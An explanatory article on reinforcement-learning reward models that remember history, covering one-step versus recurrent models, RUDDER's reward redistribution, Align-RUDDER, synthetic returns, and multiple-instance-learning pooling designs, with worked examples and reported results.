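# Recurrent and multiple-instance-learning reward models trained on episode and segment labels

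## What is a reward model with memory, and what labels is it trained on?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as the position of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its *policy*. One run from a starting state to a stopping point is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. In the textbook setting, the agent also receives a number, the *reward*, at every step. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*, and training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

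For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that folds clothes. An observer can easily tell whether the robot succeeded, but would struggle to put a reliable number on each movement. A *reward model* is a function that assigns a numerical reward to the agent's behaviour and is learned from people's judgements, or a simulation of them, instead of being written by a programmer. Once trained, it can score every step the agent takes, which matters because agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and no person could rate it all.

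### Scoring each step alone

The usual design goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A neural network takes in one state and one action and outputs a number, and the score for a longer stretch of behaviour is the sum of those numbers. For a trajectory $\xi$ of $T$ steps, with state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, the return is

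$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t).$$

A reward of this form is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. A model that follows the formula is a *one-step reward model*. One-step models are still the default. The preference-learning system in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) is built around a Markovian network, and the reward model in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums its per-step predictions over a clip.

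The formula assumes that whoever judged the episode in effect rated each moment separately and added up the ratings. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces simulated tasks in which that assumption fails.

### The key and the treasure

The agent moves around a square, and the state contains only its position. One zone of the square contains a key and another contains treasure. Each step in the treasure zone earns 1 point if the agent has already visited the key zone. All other steps earn 0 points.

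Suppose the agent goes exactly once around a closed loop that crosses both zones, pausing so that it spends 10 steps in the treasure zone. On path A, it joins the loop just before the key zone, collects the key, and then spends its 10 steps in the treasure zone, for a return of 10. On path B, it joins just before the treasure zone, spends its 10 steps there without the key, and collects the key only afterwards, for a return of 0.

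Both paths visit the same positions the same number of times. Suppose a one-step model gives position $p$ the reward $r(p)$, and write $n(p)$ for the number of steps spent there. The predicted return is $\sum_p n(p)\,r(p)$, and since $n(p)$ is identical for A and B, the model must predict the same total, call it $c$, for both. This holds for every possible choice of $r$. The best that training can do is to choose $c$ so as to minimise the squared error

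$$(10 - c)^2 + (0 - c)^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 5$. The model is then wrong by 5 on each path, and no amount of extra data about these two paths will help.

| Path | Order of zones | True return | Best one-step prediction | Prediction with a memory of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | key, then treasure | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | treasure, then key | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Giving the model actions as input does not help, because the agent goes round the loop in the same direction both times, so the state-action pairs match too. The model predicts 5 because the data holds equal numbers of both paths. With three copies of path A for every copy of path B, it would predict 7.5. The model would most likely assign the 5 points to the treasure zone, at half a point per step. An agent trained to maximise this predicted reward will walk straight to the treasure, skip the key and earn no real reward.

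Early and colleagues ran the task with 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves each, chosen so that half of them reached the treasure while holding the key. On test episodes, the one-step model's mean squared error in predicting the return was 7.76. Their three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

### Adding a hidden state

What the one-step model lacks is a record of the key. Early and colleagues add one in the form of a *hidden state* $h$, which accumulates over the episode and enters the reward:

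$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The function $\delta$ updates the memory, and $h_0$ is the memory's fixed starting value. The reward uses $h_{t+1}$ rather than $h_t$ because the current state and action update the memory before the reward is computed. In the key task, $h_0 = 0$, $\delta$ sets $h$ to 1 when the agent enters the key zone and otherwise leaves it unchanged, and $R$ equals $h_{t+1}$ inside the treasure zone and 0 outside it. These rewards correctly sum to 10 for path A and 0 for path B. A reward that depends on earlier steps in this way is *non-Markovian*.

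The formulation only covers problems where the hidden state depends on what happens in the environment but never influences it. Holding the key changes what the agent earns in the treasure zone but not where it can go. If the key also opened a locked door, the agent's movement would depend on hidden information, and the problem would belong to the wider and harder class of partially observable environments. The hidden state can still represent either a fact about the environment, like the key, or something in the mind of the person who rates the episode.

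Adding a "has key" flag to the state would make the reward Markovian again. More generally, as *On Training in Imagination* (2026) points out, a state that includes a summary of the past can capture any dependence on the past. But the designer has to know beforehand what belongs in the summary. A simpler alternative is to show the model a short window of recent observations, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari games, where their reward depended on the last four. Four observations don't help if the agent picked up the key forty steps ago. In a footnote, their paper suggests using a recurrent neural network for rewards that depend on the whole sequence.

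Learning the model means estimating the reward function, the update rule and the starting value together. Given $N$ episodes $\xi_i$ with known returns, Early and colleagues look for the estimates $R'$, $\delta'$ and $h'_0$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{G}_i - G_i\big)^2, \qquad \hat{G}_i = \sum_{t} R'(s_t, a_t, h'_{t+1}).$$

Here $G_i$ is the known return of episode $i$ and $\hat{G}_i$ is the model's prediction of it. The second sum runs over the steps of that episode, and each $h'_{t+1}$ comes from applying $\delta'$ step by step from $h'_0$. The objective depends only on the total predicted reward for each episode. If an episode has a return of 10, predicting 1 point on each of ten steps gives the same loss as predicting 10 points on a single step, provided the totals are also right on all the other episodes. A good fit to returns therefore doesn't show that the rewards at individual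 steps are sensible. Memory makes this ambiguity worse. In episodes of fixed length, a network that can count steps could predict zero reward until the last step and then the entire return, and its squared error would be zero.

### How an LSTM or GRU keeps its memory

The usual way to learn $\delta$ is a recurrent neural network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next. A plain recurrent network rewrites the whole vector at every step, and it learns long dependencies badly because the training signal tends to shrink on its way back through all the rewrites. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, protects its memory with *gates*. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state and then multiplies, entry by entry (written $\odot$), into another vector.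 The LSTM keeps a separate memory cell $c$ and updates it by

$$c_{t+1} = f_t \odot c_t + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = o_t \odot \tanh(c_{t+1}).$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content available at step $t$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result is passed to the rest of the network. (Strictly, $c$ and $h$ together play the part of the hidden state in the reward formula.) In the key task, a cell entry would record the key if its forget gate stayed near 1 throughout and its input gate opened only in the key zone. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler version without the separate cell. Its update is $h_{t+1} = (1 - z_t) \odot h_t + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, where the update gate $z_t$ sets the balance between old and new content. A reset gate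 controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. Both networks learn how to set their gates during training, and the importance of keys is not built in. Early and colleagues did use some prior knowledge of their tasks. They limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew that two were enough to hold the relevant history in every task.

### Returns, verdicts and comparisons

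The label in that work is the return of the whole episode. Numerical labels like this are informative and easy to learn from, as Early and colleagues acknowledge, but people find it easier to give cruder judgements. Much of the literature uses other labels.

Some of these attach to a *segment*, a stretch of consecutive steps. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, cut an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and consider two labels. A *sum label* is the total of the rewards in the segment, plus some noise. A *yes/no label* is a thumbs up or thumbs down, and if $G_{\text{seg}}$ is the segment's total reward, the chance of a thumbs up is

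$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-G_{\text{seg}})}.$$

A segment with a total of 0 gets a thumbs up half the time, and one with a total of 2 gets a thumbs up about 88% of the time. With $m = 1$, the label covers the whole episode. With $m = H$ and sum labels, the agent gets a reward at every step, as in the textbook setting. The motivating case is a driving log, where a rater can judge how the car handled an intersection more easily than each turn of the wheel or the whole journey. Labels can also be finer than yes or no. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the rater assigns a whole episode one of several grades.

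Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. A contractor watched two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each and marked one as better, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the model's summed rewards for the two clips, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(G_1)}{\exp(G_1) + \exp(G_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(G_1 - G_2))}.$$

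This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to the Elo ratings used in chess, and training moves its predicted probabilities towards the recorded choices. The right-hand form is the yes/no formula with the difference between two totals in place of a single total. Comparisons between equally long clips therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every step leaves the prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing the learned rewards to a mean of zero. The reward model in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* has the same ambiguity, and its training adds a penalty on rewards that are very large or change sharply from step to step.

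The label and the model can be chosen independently. Most work on segment labels and comparisons uses a one-step reward, but $R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$ can replace it in any of these formulas.

### Episodes as bags

Each of these labels applies to a group of steps, and the individual steps have no labels. In machine learning, this setting is called *multiple-instance learning* (MIL), the groups are called *bags*, and the items in them are called *instances*. In a typical example, a pathologist marks a microscope slide as cancerous without saying which patch of tissue contains the tumour.

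Early and colleagues noticed that the squared-error objective above is already a MIL problem. The episode is the bag, each state-action pair is an instance, the return is the bag's label, and the unobserved per-step rewards are the instance labels. Segments fit the same framing. In Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, a bag is any run of consecutive steps that shares one reward, from a single step to the full episode.

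The simplest MIL methods treat a bag as an unordered set of independent instances, with repeats allowed. Applied to trajectories, this gives the one-step reward model, which can't distinguish paths A and B in the key task because they contain the same instances in a different order. Modelling an episode requires an ordered bag, in which earlier instances can change the value of later ones. MIL researchers had already used LSTMs for ordered bags, and Early and colleagues built their reward models from one of those designs.

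### Simulated labels

Most studies in this field get their labels from an *oracle*, a program that computes the label from a reward function known to the experimenters and hidden from the model. For a return label, the oracle adds up the true rewards. For a comparison, it does this for both clips and picks the one with the larger total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two practical reasons for using an oracle in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. Human input is too slow for testing many algorithms, and a known reward function lets experimenters measure how well the trained agent performs. An oracle is also useful for testing reward models with memory because it has the true reward for every step. Experimenters can compare the model's predictions with these instance labels, which it never saw, and detect a model that predicts the total correctly but gets the individual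 steps wrong.

Lee and colleagues object that a perfect oracle is an unrealistic stand-in for a person, so they add simulated teachers with faults, such as one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that puts more weight on the end of a clip. The later *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* also uses imperfect labels. Its scripted labeller gives good/bad verdicts, and the experimenters corrupt 16% or 28% of them. Unlike earlier oracles, those of Early and colleagues give rewards that depend on history, but the experimenters still wrote the rule for that dependence.

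Direct comparisons of scripted and human labels are less common. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one, using the same method with both kinds of labels on seven simulated robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Two of the seven scripted results are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are rough. The gap also varied widely between datasets. On one walking dataset, the score was 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human ones, while on a hopping robot the human labels did slightly better.

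## How does a network that predicts the return produce a reward for each step?

In *RUDDER* (return decomposition for delayed rewards), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train an LSTM to predict the final return at every step of the episode, which makes it less likely to predict the return only at the last step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction at that step. If the predicted return jumps when the agent picks up a key, the reward for the pickup is the size of the jump. Spreading an episode's return over its steps so that the total stays the same is called *reward redistribution*. The labels in RUDDER's experiments are returns computed by simulators and games, not people's judgements.

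### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a pocket watch repairer deciding whether a brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known. The repair costs come immediately, but the delivery costs come later and vary with the weather and other things unrelated to the brand.

A learning agent has two standard ways to learn from delayed rewards. *Monte Carlo* learning averages the total reward that follows a decision. It is right in the long run but noisy, because the total includes later rewards unrelated to the decision. *Temporal-difference* learning updates the estimate for each step from the estimate for the next one, so the effect of a late reward spreads backwards gradually. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its initial error grows exponentially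 with the delay.

Their alternative is to change the rewards so that the expected future reward is zero. If a brand's expected delivery cost is recorded at the time of repair, the repairer only has to average the immediate costs. Estimating the delivery cost is an ordinary prediction problem, since a model can learn from records of completed deliveries.

### From predictions to rewards

Let $g_t$ be the LSTM's prediction of the final return after it has seen steps 0 to $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. Set $g_{-1} = 0$. The redistributed reward is

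$$\hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

When these are added up, each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the last one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r_t = (g_0 - 0) + (g_1 - g_0) + \dots + (g_{T-1} - g_{T-2}) = g_{T-1}.$$

This is a telescoping sum. The rewards always add up to the network's final prediction, whatever path the predictions took to get there.

The differences are only useful if $g_t$ is a real prediction at every step, so the training loss has to cover every step. In the Atari version, the main term is the squared error of the last prediction. Three further terms are added, each with a weight of a tenth: the average squared error over all steps, the error in forecasting the network's own output ten steps ahead, and the error on some auxiliary predictions, such as the reward over the next 10 and 50 frames. The first two added terms push the network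 to register an event as soon as it happens. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) reimplements RUDDER for a watch-repair task and gives the every-step error a weight of a half. One of Early and colleagues' models, an LSTM that summarises the episode in a single vector, also gets its step rewards from differences, but it is not trained on partial episodes.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other ways of dividing a prediction among the steps, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both trace the final prediction back to its inputs, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened after it. This makes the rewards noisier, so they preferred to use the differences between consecutive predictions.

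The early predictions don't have to be accurate, which would be difficult with most of the episode still to come. A prediction at step $t$ combines the effect of what has already happened with a guess about the rest. Two consecutive predictions share almost the same guess, so an error in it mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried using an LSTM as an ordinary value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come, but it failed. On one of their test tasks, RUDDER found the solution while the LSTM's errors were still too large for it to work as a value function. They explain that learning starts at the end of the episode, where the return is easiest to predict, and that the network learns from its errors there to store the early events that matter.

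### The key and the treasure again

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent takes the key, walks to the treasure zone and earns 60 points there. The LSTM predicts 10 at the start, roughly what an average episode earns. Its prediction rises to 50 when the agent takes the key and to 60 when it enters the treasure zone.

| Moment | Points from the environment | Prediction | Redistributed reward |
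|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wandering | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Taking the key | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Walking to the treasure | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Entering the treasure zone | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Remaining steps in the zone | 59 | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **60** |

The environment gives all 60 points in the treasure zone, but redistribution assigns 40 of them to the key. The 10 points for the first step are the same in every episode with the same start, so they don't affect the agent's choices. The redistributed rewards therefore measure how much each step changed the predicted return, not what the environment gave at that step. This is more useful for training an agent, because the reward comes when the agent makes the important choice.

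Now suppose the agent takes the key but never reaches the treasure. The prediction rises from 10 to 50, then falls to 0 as time runs out. Taking the key still earns 40, and the later steps lose 50 in total. Including the initial 10, the rewards sum to 0, the correct return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues see this as a reason to train on recordings of human experts, since a good move earns its reward even in an episode that a later mistake ruins.

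### When the prediction is wrong

Telescoping makes the rewards add up to the predicted return, not the true one. If the true return were 57 and the network finished on 60, the agent would receive 3 points too many. RUDDER corrects this with one extra reward after the last step,

$$\hat r_T = G - g_{T-1},$$

where $G$ is the true return. Here that is $-3$, and the total becomes 57.

A mismatch between the predicted and actual return can come from an error in the network or from chance in the environment, as when the same behaviour is rewarded only some of the time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that early in training there is no way to tell which. The correction is also a delayed reward, so if the network predicts poorly, the agent still faces much of the original problem of delayed reward. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses the same correction to train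 a conversational agent, assigning its last turn the outcome of the conversation minus the credit already given to earlier turns.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem applies to episodes that end and have no discounting, so a late reward counts as much as an early one. If a redistribution leaves the return of every episode unchanged, each policy has the same expected return under the new rewards as under the old ones, so the best policies are the same too. This holds even when the predictions are poor, provided the end-of-episode correction is in place. A bad redistribution can still slow learning down.

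The second theorem describes the ideal redistribution. It uses the *Q-value* $q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if, at every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. They prove that this holds exactly when the expected reward at each step is the difference between consecutive Q-values of the original problem:

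$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_t] = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The LSTM approximates this with its own predictions. By the third theorem, the average immediate reward for an action then equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state. The ranking of actions within a state therefore does not change, and the best one can be found by averaging immediate rewards.

These two results assume more than the first. The original problem must be Markovian and give its accumulated reward at the end, so the final state and action must contain all the information that reward depends on. The key-and-treasure task meets this condition only if the state also records the key and the points earned so far. The ideal redistribution also depends on the policy, so it changes as the agent improves, and the network has to keep learning alongside the agent. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say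 that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove, because learning can settle at a stable point that isn't optimal.

The ideal redistributed reward generally isn't Markovian, even when the original reward is, because it depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. The rewards from an LSTM can depend on the whole episode so far. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) extends the optimality result to rewards that depend on longer histories, provided their expected values are still differences of Q-values.

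### Explaining away

Requiring the final state to carry everything needed to predict the return can lead the network to credit the wrong step. Suppose the state includes a "has key" flag that stays on once the agent has the key. The network can then predict the return at the end of the episode by reading the flag in the last state, without remembering the pickup. It may therefore give the credit to a late step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*, because later states account for the return and the action that caused it gets no credit.

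To counter explaining away, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The difference in the key flag is 1 at the pickup and 0 everywhere else, so the information appears only once and the network has to store it at that moment. In theory, the differences should be statistically independent, so that the network can't infer an earlier one from a later one. Real observations rarely satisfy this. The Atari network received the difference between two frames along with the full current frame, and the researchers attribute their poor result on the game Double Dunk to explaining away.

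### Why an LSTM and not a feedforward network

A feedforward network, which has no memory, could also learn to predict the return from each state and action, and the differences between its predictions could serve as rewards. But it has to make each prediction from scratch. Suppose the true expected return stays at 50 for three steps and the network predicts 48, 53 and 49. The differences would give rewards of +5 and −4, even though the expected return didn't change.

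An LSTM is less prone to this, and the paper gives three reasons. First, its prediction changes mainly when it writes to memory, which it learns to do only when an event gives strong evidence of a change in the return, so the reward is zero by default. Second, its errors tend to be smaller because it can reuse what it has stored. Third, consecutive predictions come from nearly the same memory, so their errors are similar and largely cancel. RUDDER's LSTMs take this further by leaving out the standard forget gate, both in the version for small tasks and in the Atari version, so they never erase what they have stored.

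Among RUDDER's limitations, Arjona-Medina and colleagues list that spurious rewards still occur and that LSTMs have problems with very long sequences. The method also may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

### Three small tasks

Each of the three artificial tasks targets a weakness of a competing method. The agents learn a table of Q-values, and their performance is the number of episodes they need to reach 90% of the best possible expected return, measured over 100 trials for each delay.

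In the first, a time bomb sits on a 31-by-31 grid. If the agent reaches the bomb, it has a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. It gets a small penalty for each move towards the bomb and a small reward for each move away. This is hard for temporal-difference learning, which has to propagate the delayed reward back through steps where the immediate rewards favour running away.

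The second task, The Choice, is a version of the watch repairer's problem. The agent picks the left or right branch of a tree and then moves through it at random. Each node it passes adds to a total that it receives at the end. Monte Carlo learning struggles here because randomness in the rest of the journey obscures the effect of the first move, which is the only one that matters.

In Trace-Back, the agent should move up and then right. It loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end of the episode, for a return of 100. Any other first two moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. After the second step, the agent moves at random. The main competing methods on this task were forms of *reward shaping*, which add a bonus to the original reward without changing the best policy.

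RUDDER was faster than every competing method on all three tasks and at every delay, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. On Trace-Back with a delay of 20 steps, it needed about 1,050 episodes on average, compared with about 35,900 for the best shaping method and about 186,900 for Q(λ), a standard temporal-difference method. The shaping methods used bonuses based on RUDDER's redistribution, so they used much the same information, but they kept the original delayed reward, which RUDDER replaces.

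Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed these small tasks to expose the faults that RUDDER is meant to fix. The results show that the mechanism works as described, but they show little about how often ordinary tasks have the same structure.

### Fifty-two Atari games

For a broader test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for training policies) with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Both versions used the same settings, which were tuned for plain PPO, and trained for 200 million frames with 3 random seeds.

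The LSTM processed games in chunks of 512 steps, with PPO's own estimate of future reward replacing the rewards after the end of each chunk. To limit the effect of a poor LSTM, the agent learned from a mixture of the original and redistributed rewards. The weight on the redistributed rewards fell as the LSTM's error in predicting the return grew, and reached zero when the error was 20% of the largest return so far.

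RUDDER scored higher in 32 games and plain PPO in 20 when scores were averaged over all of training, a measure that favours fast learners. Over the last ten games played in training, the split was 29 to 23. These margins are thin. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

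The differences within single games are much larger, in both directions:

| Game | PPO, final score | PPO with RUDDER, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues identify the first four as the games where a high score depends mainly on learning a delayed reward. In Bowling, the agent gets its score only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moves the reward to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins. In Venture, RUDDER rewards the agent for entering a room with treasure, well before the agent picks the treasure up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero and overfitted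 to the first levels in Qbert. Skiing also gives its reward only at the end of the episode, but it isn't among the four, and RUDDER made no difference there.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that RUDDER did worse on a significant portion of the games even though, in theory, it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reviewer asked for a closer analysis of when it fails. The theorem can hold despite these scores because an agent trained on a fixed number of frames may be far from the optimal policy, and misleading rewards can keep it from getting closer. Another reviewer admired the work but worried that the engineering needed for Atari would discourage others from using it.

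### Replacing the LSTM

An LSTM needs many episodes to learn from, including some with high returns, which an agent may almost never produce in a difficult task. Patil and colleagues' Align-RUDDER instead assumes that a few successful demonstrations are available. It borrows sequence alignment from biology, where researchers line up related protein sequences to find the parts conserved by evolution. Align-RUDDER turns each demonstration into a sequence of events, such as obtaining a particular tool, and lines up the shared events to build a profile of how the task usually goes. After each step of a new episode, it scores how well the episode so far matches the profile, and the reward is the change in that score. The end-of-episode correction stays the same.

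Patil and colleagues compared alignment with an LSTM on a one-dimensional corridor where the agent must collect a key and then open a chest. They counted a key event as detected if its reward was above the episode's average. With 2, 5 or 10 training episodes, alignment detected 96% of the key events on average and the LSTM 46%. In Minecraft, where the agent was rewarded only for mining a diamond, Align-RUDDER used ten human demonstrations to split the job into 31 sub-tasks and obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. This low rate is about what an agent would get by succeeding at each sub-task 80% of the time.

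The method depends on the demonstrations sharing a strategy and on a small vocabulary of events, ideally around 20. If the alignment finds nothing in common, the correction gives the whole return at the end, and the agent faces the same delayed reward as before. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to segments of a language model's written reasoning. It rewards a segment for raising the probability that the model itself assigns to the known correct answer and solution, without a separate LSTM.

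### Explaining each reward by earlier states

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, take a different route. Their network doesn't predict the episode's return. It predicts the reward at each step $t$ from the states that came before, by minimising

$$\Big(r_t - w(s_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k) - b(s_t)\Big)^2.$$

The term $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone. Each earlier state $s_k$ adds a contribution $c(s_k)$, and the gate $w(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much these contributions count at time $t$. After training, $c(s)$ estimates how much being in state $s$ adds to a later reward. This estimate is the *synthetic return*. The agent receives it immediately as part of its training reward, $\alpha\,c(s_t) + \beta\,r_t$, where the experimenter chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

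In the Key-to-Door task, the agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, then 60 steps in a room where each apple is worth 1 point, and finally reaches a door worth 5 points if it has the key. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but never learned to pick up the key reliably. An agent with synthetic returns learned both. Its $c$ spiked when it picked up the key and stayed close to zero for most of the remaining steps, including those where it collected apples. Because $b$ accounts for the apple rewards, they don't interfere with the credit for the key.

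Raposo and colleagues argue that their method is easier to use than RUDDER because it predicts one step's reward at a time and can train on short stretches of experience, without running an LSTM through the entire sequence. But the synthetic returns don't have to add up to the true return, so RUDDER's guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply. If several earlier states predict the same reward equally well, the split of credit between them is arbitrary. The gate is also based on the assumption that the past matters only at a few moments, and they expect the method to do worse where that isn't true.

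Their most striking result is on Skiing, where an agent with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best run of Agent57, the first deep-learning agent to reach that level. The same agent without synthetic returns failed to learn. RUDDER's flat score on the game comes from a much shorter run of 200 million frames, so it isn't directly comparable. Raposo and colleagues plotted only the four best seeds for each agent and report that results on Skiing still varied substantially with the seed and settings.

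## Is it better to predict each step's reward or the whole episode's return?

An LSTM that predicts an episode's return gives step rewards only indirectly, as differences between its successive predictions. A network can instead output a reward at every step and learn to make those rewards add up to the known return. Researchers in multiple-instance learning have long had the same choice, and they usually found that models of the whole bag predicted bag labels slightly better. In Early and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, however, the two approaches predicted returns about equally well, and the network that output step rewards estimated the true step rewards much more accurately.

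### Two ways to label a bag

An *instance-space* model scores every instance in a bag and combines the scores into the bag's label. An *embedding-space* model turns every instance into a vector, merges the vectors into a single one for the whole bag, and predicts the label from that. For a bag of instances $x_1, \dots, x_K$,

$$\text{instance space: } \hat Y = \text{pool}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_K)\big), \qquad \text{embedding space: } \hat Y = g\big(\text{pool}(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_K))\big).$$

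The function $f$ returns a number, or score, for each instance in the instance-space formula and a vector in the embedding-space formula, where a second network $g$ turns the pooled vector into a label. *Pooling* combines the outputs of $f$, for example by taking their sum, average or maximum. A one-step reward model is an instance-space model that pools by summing, and its scores are the rewards. An embedding-space model does not score single instances.

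Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks*, built an instance-space network, mi-Net, and an embedding-space network, MI-Net, and tested both on five standard datasets. In one of these, the bag is a drug molecule, the instances are the shapes it can take, and the label records whether it binds to a target. MI-Net was more accurate on four of the five datasets, but always by less than one percentage point, and the datasets had only 92 to 200 bags each. The evidence from 20 text datasets is stronger. MI-Net was ahead on 17 of them and averaged 76.6% accuracy, against 73.7% for mi-Net.

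Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) give a reason for this in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. The instance labels are unknown, so an instance scorer may be poorly trained, and its errors carry over into the bag's predicted label. An embedding-space model predicts the bag's label without scoring instances first. Instance scores are useful for showing which instances caused the label, but Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work that found them inaccurate.

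In their own results, the choice of pooling seems to matter as much as the choice of space. They classified microscope images of tissue as cancerous or not, treating small patches of each image as the instances. With average pooling, the embedding-space network clearly beat the instance-space one, by 74.1% to 67.2% on breast tissue and 86.0% to 77.2% on colon tissue. With maximum pooling, it did slightly worse on both. Averaging works poorly for instance scores here because one cancerous patch among hundreds hardly changes the average.

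In reward modelling, the right way to pool step predictions is known in advance, because the return is the sum of the step rewards, at least when an oracle computes the labels. An instance-space reward model that sums its outputs therefore has the correct structure, so the MIL results probably overstate its disadvantage.

### Could attention weights serve as rewards?

Ilse and colleagues proposed a compromise between the two designs. Their network is an embedding-space model, but it pools with a weighted average whose weights it learns:

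$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\big(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\big)}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector for instance $k$ (not a recurrent network's memory), and $w$ and $V$ hold learned parameters. The weights $a_k$ are positive and add up to 1, and instances with larger weights count more towards the label. In bags of handwritten digits, where a bag is positive if it contains a 9, the network gave its largest weights to the nines. It also reached 90.4% accuracy on the colon images, better than the networks with fixed pooling.

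Attention weights make poor rewards, though. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1 whatever the return is. A weight measures how much an instance mattered, but not whether it helped or hurt. If a zone gives the agent −1 per step early in an episode and +1 per step later, both kinds of step could get large weights because both matter. This form of attention also ignores order, because each weight depends only on the contents of the bag. It would give the same prediction whether the agent collects the key first or last.

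Later work on time series found a way to keep the weights and also get a signed score for each moment. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, treat a time series as a bag and its time points as instances. Their *conjunctive pooling* computes an attention weight $a_j$ and a class score $\hat y_j$ separately for each of the $t$ time points, and the prediction is the average of the products:

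$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_j\, \hat y_j.$$

This is an instance-space model, because each product is one time point's contribution. It averaged 84.6% accuracy across 85 public datasets and three types of network, compared with 84.1% for the usual embedding-space design. The difference is well within the reported error of about 0.9 points, so scoring individual time points did not measurably reduce accuracy.

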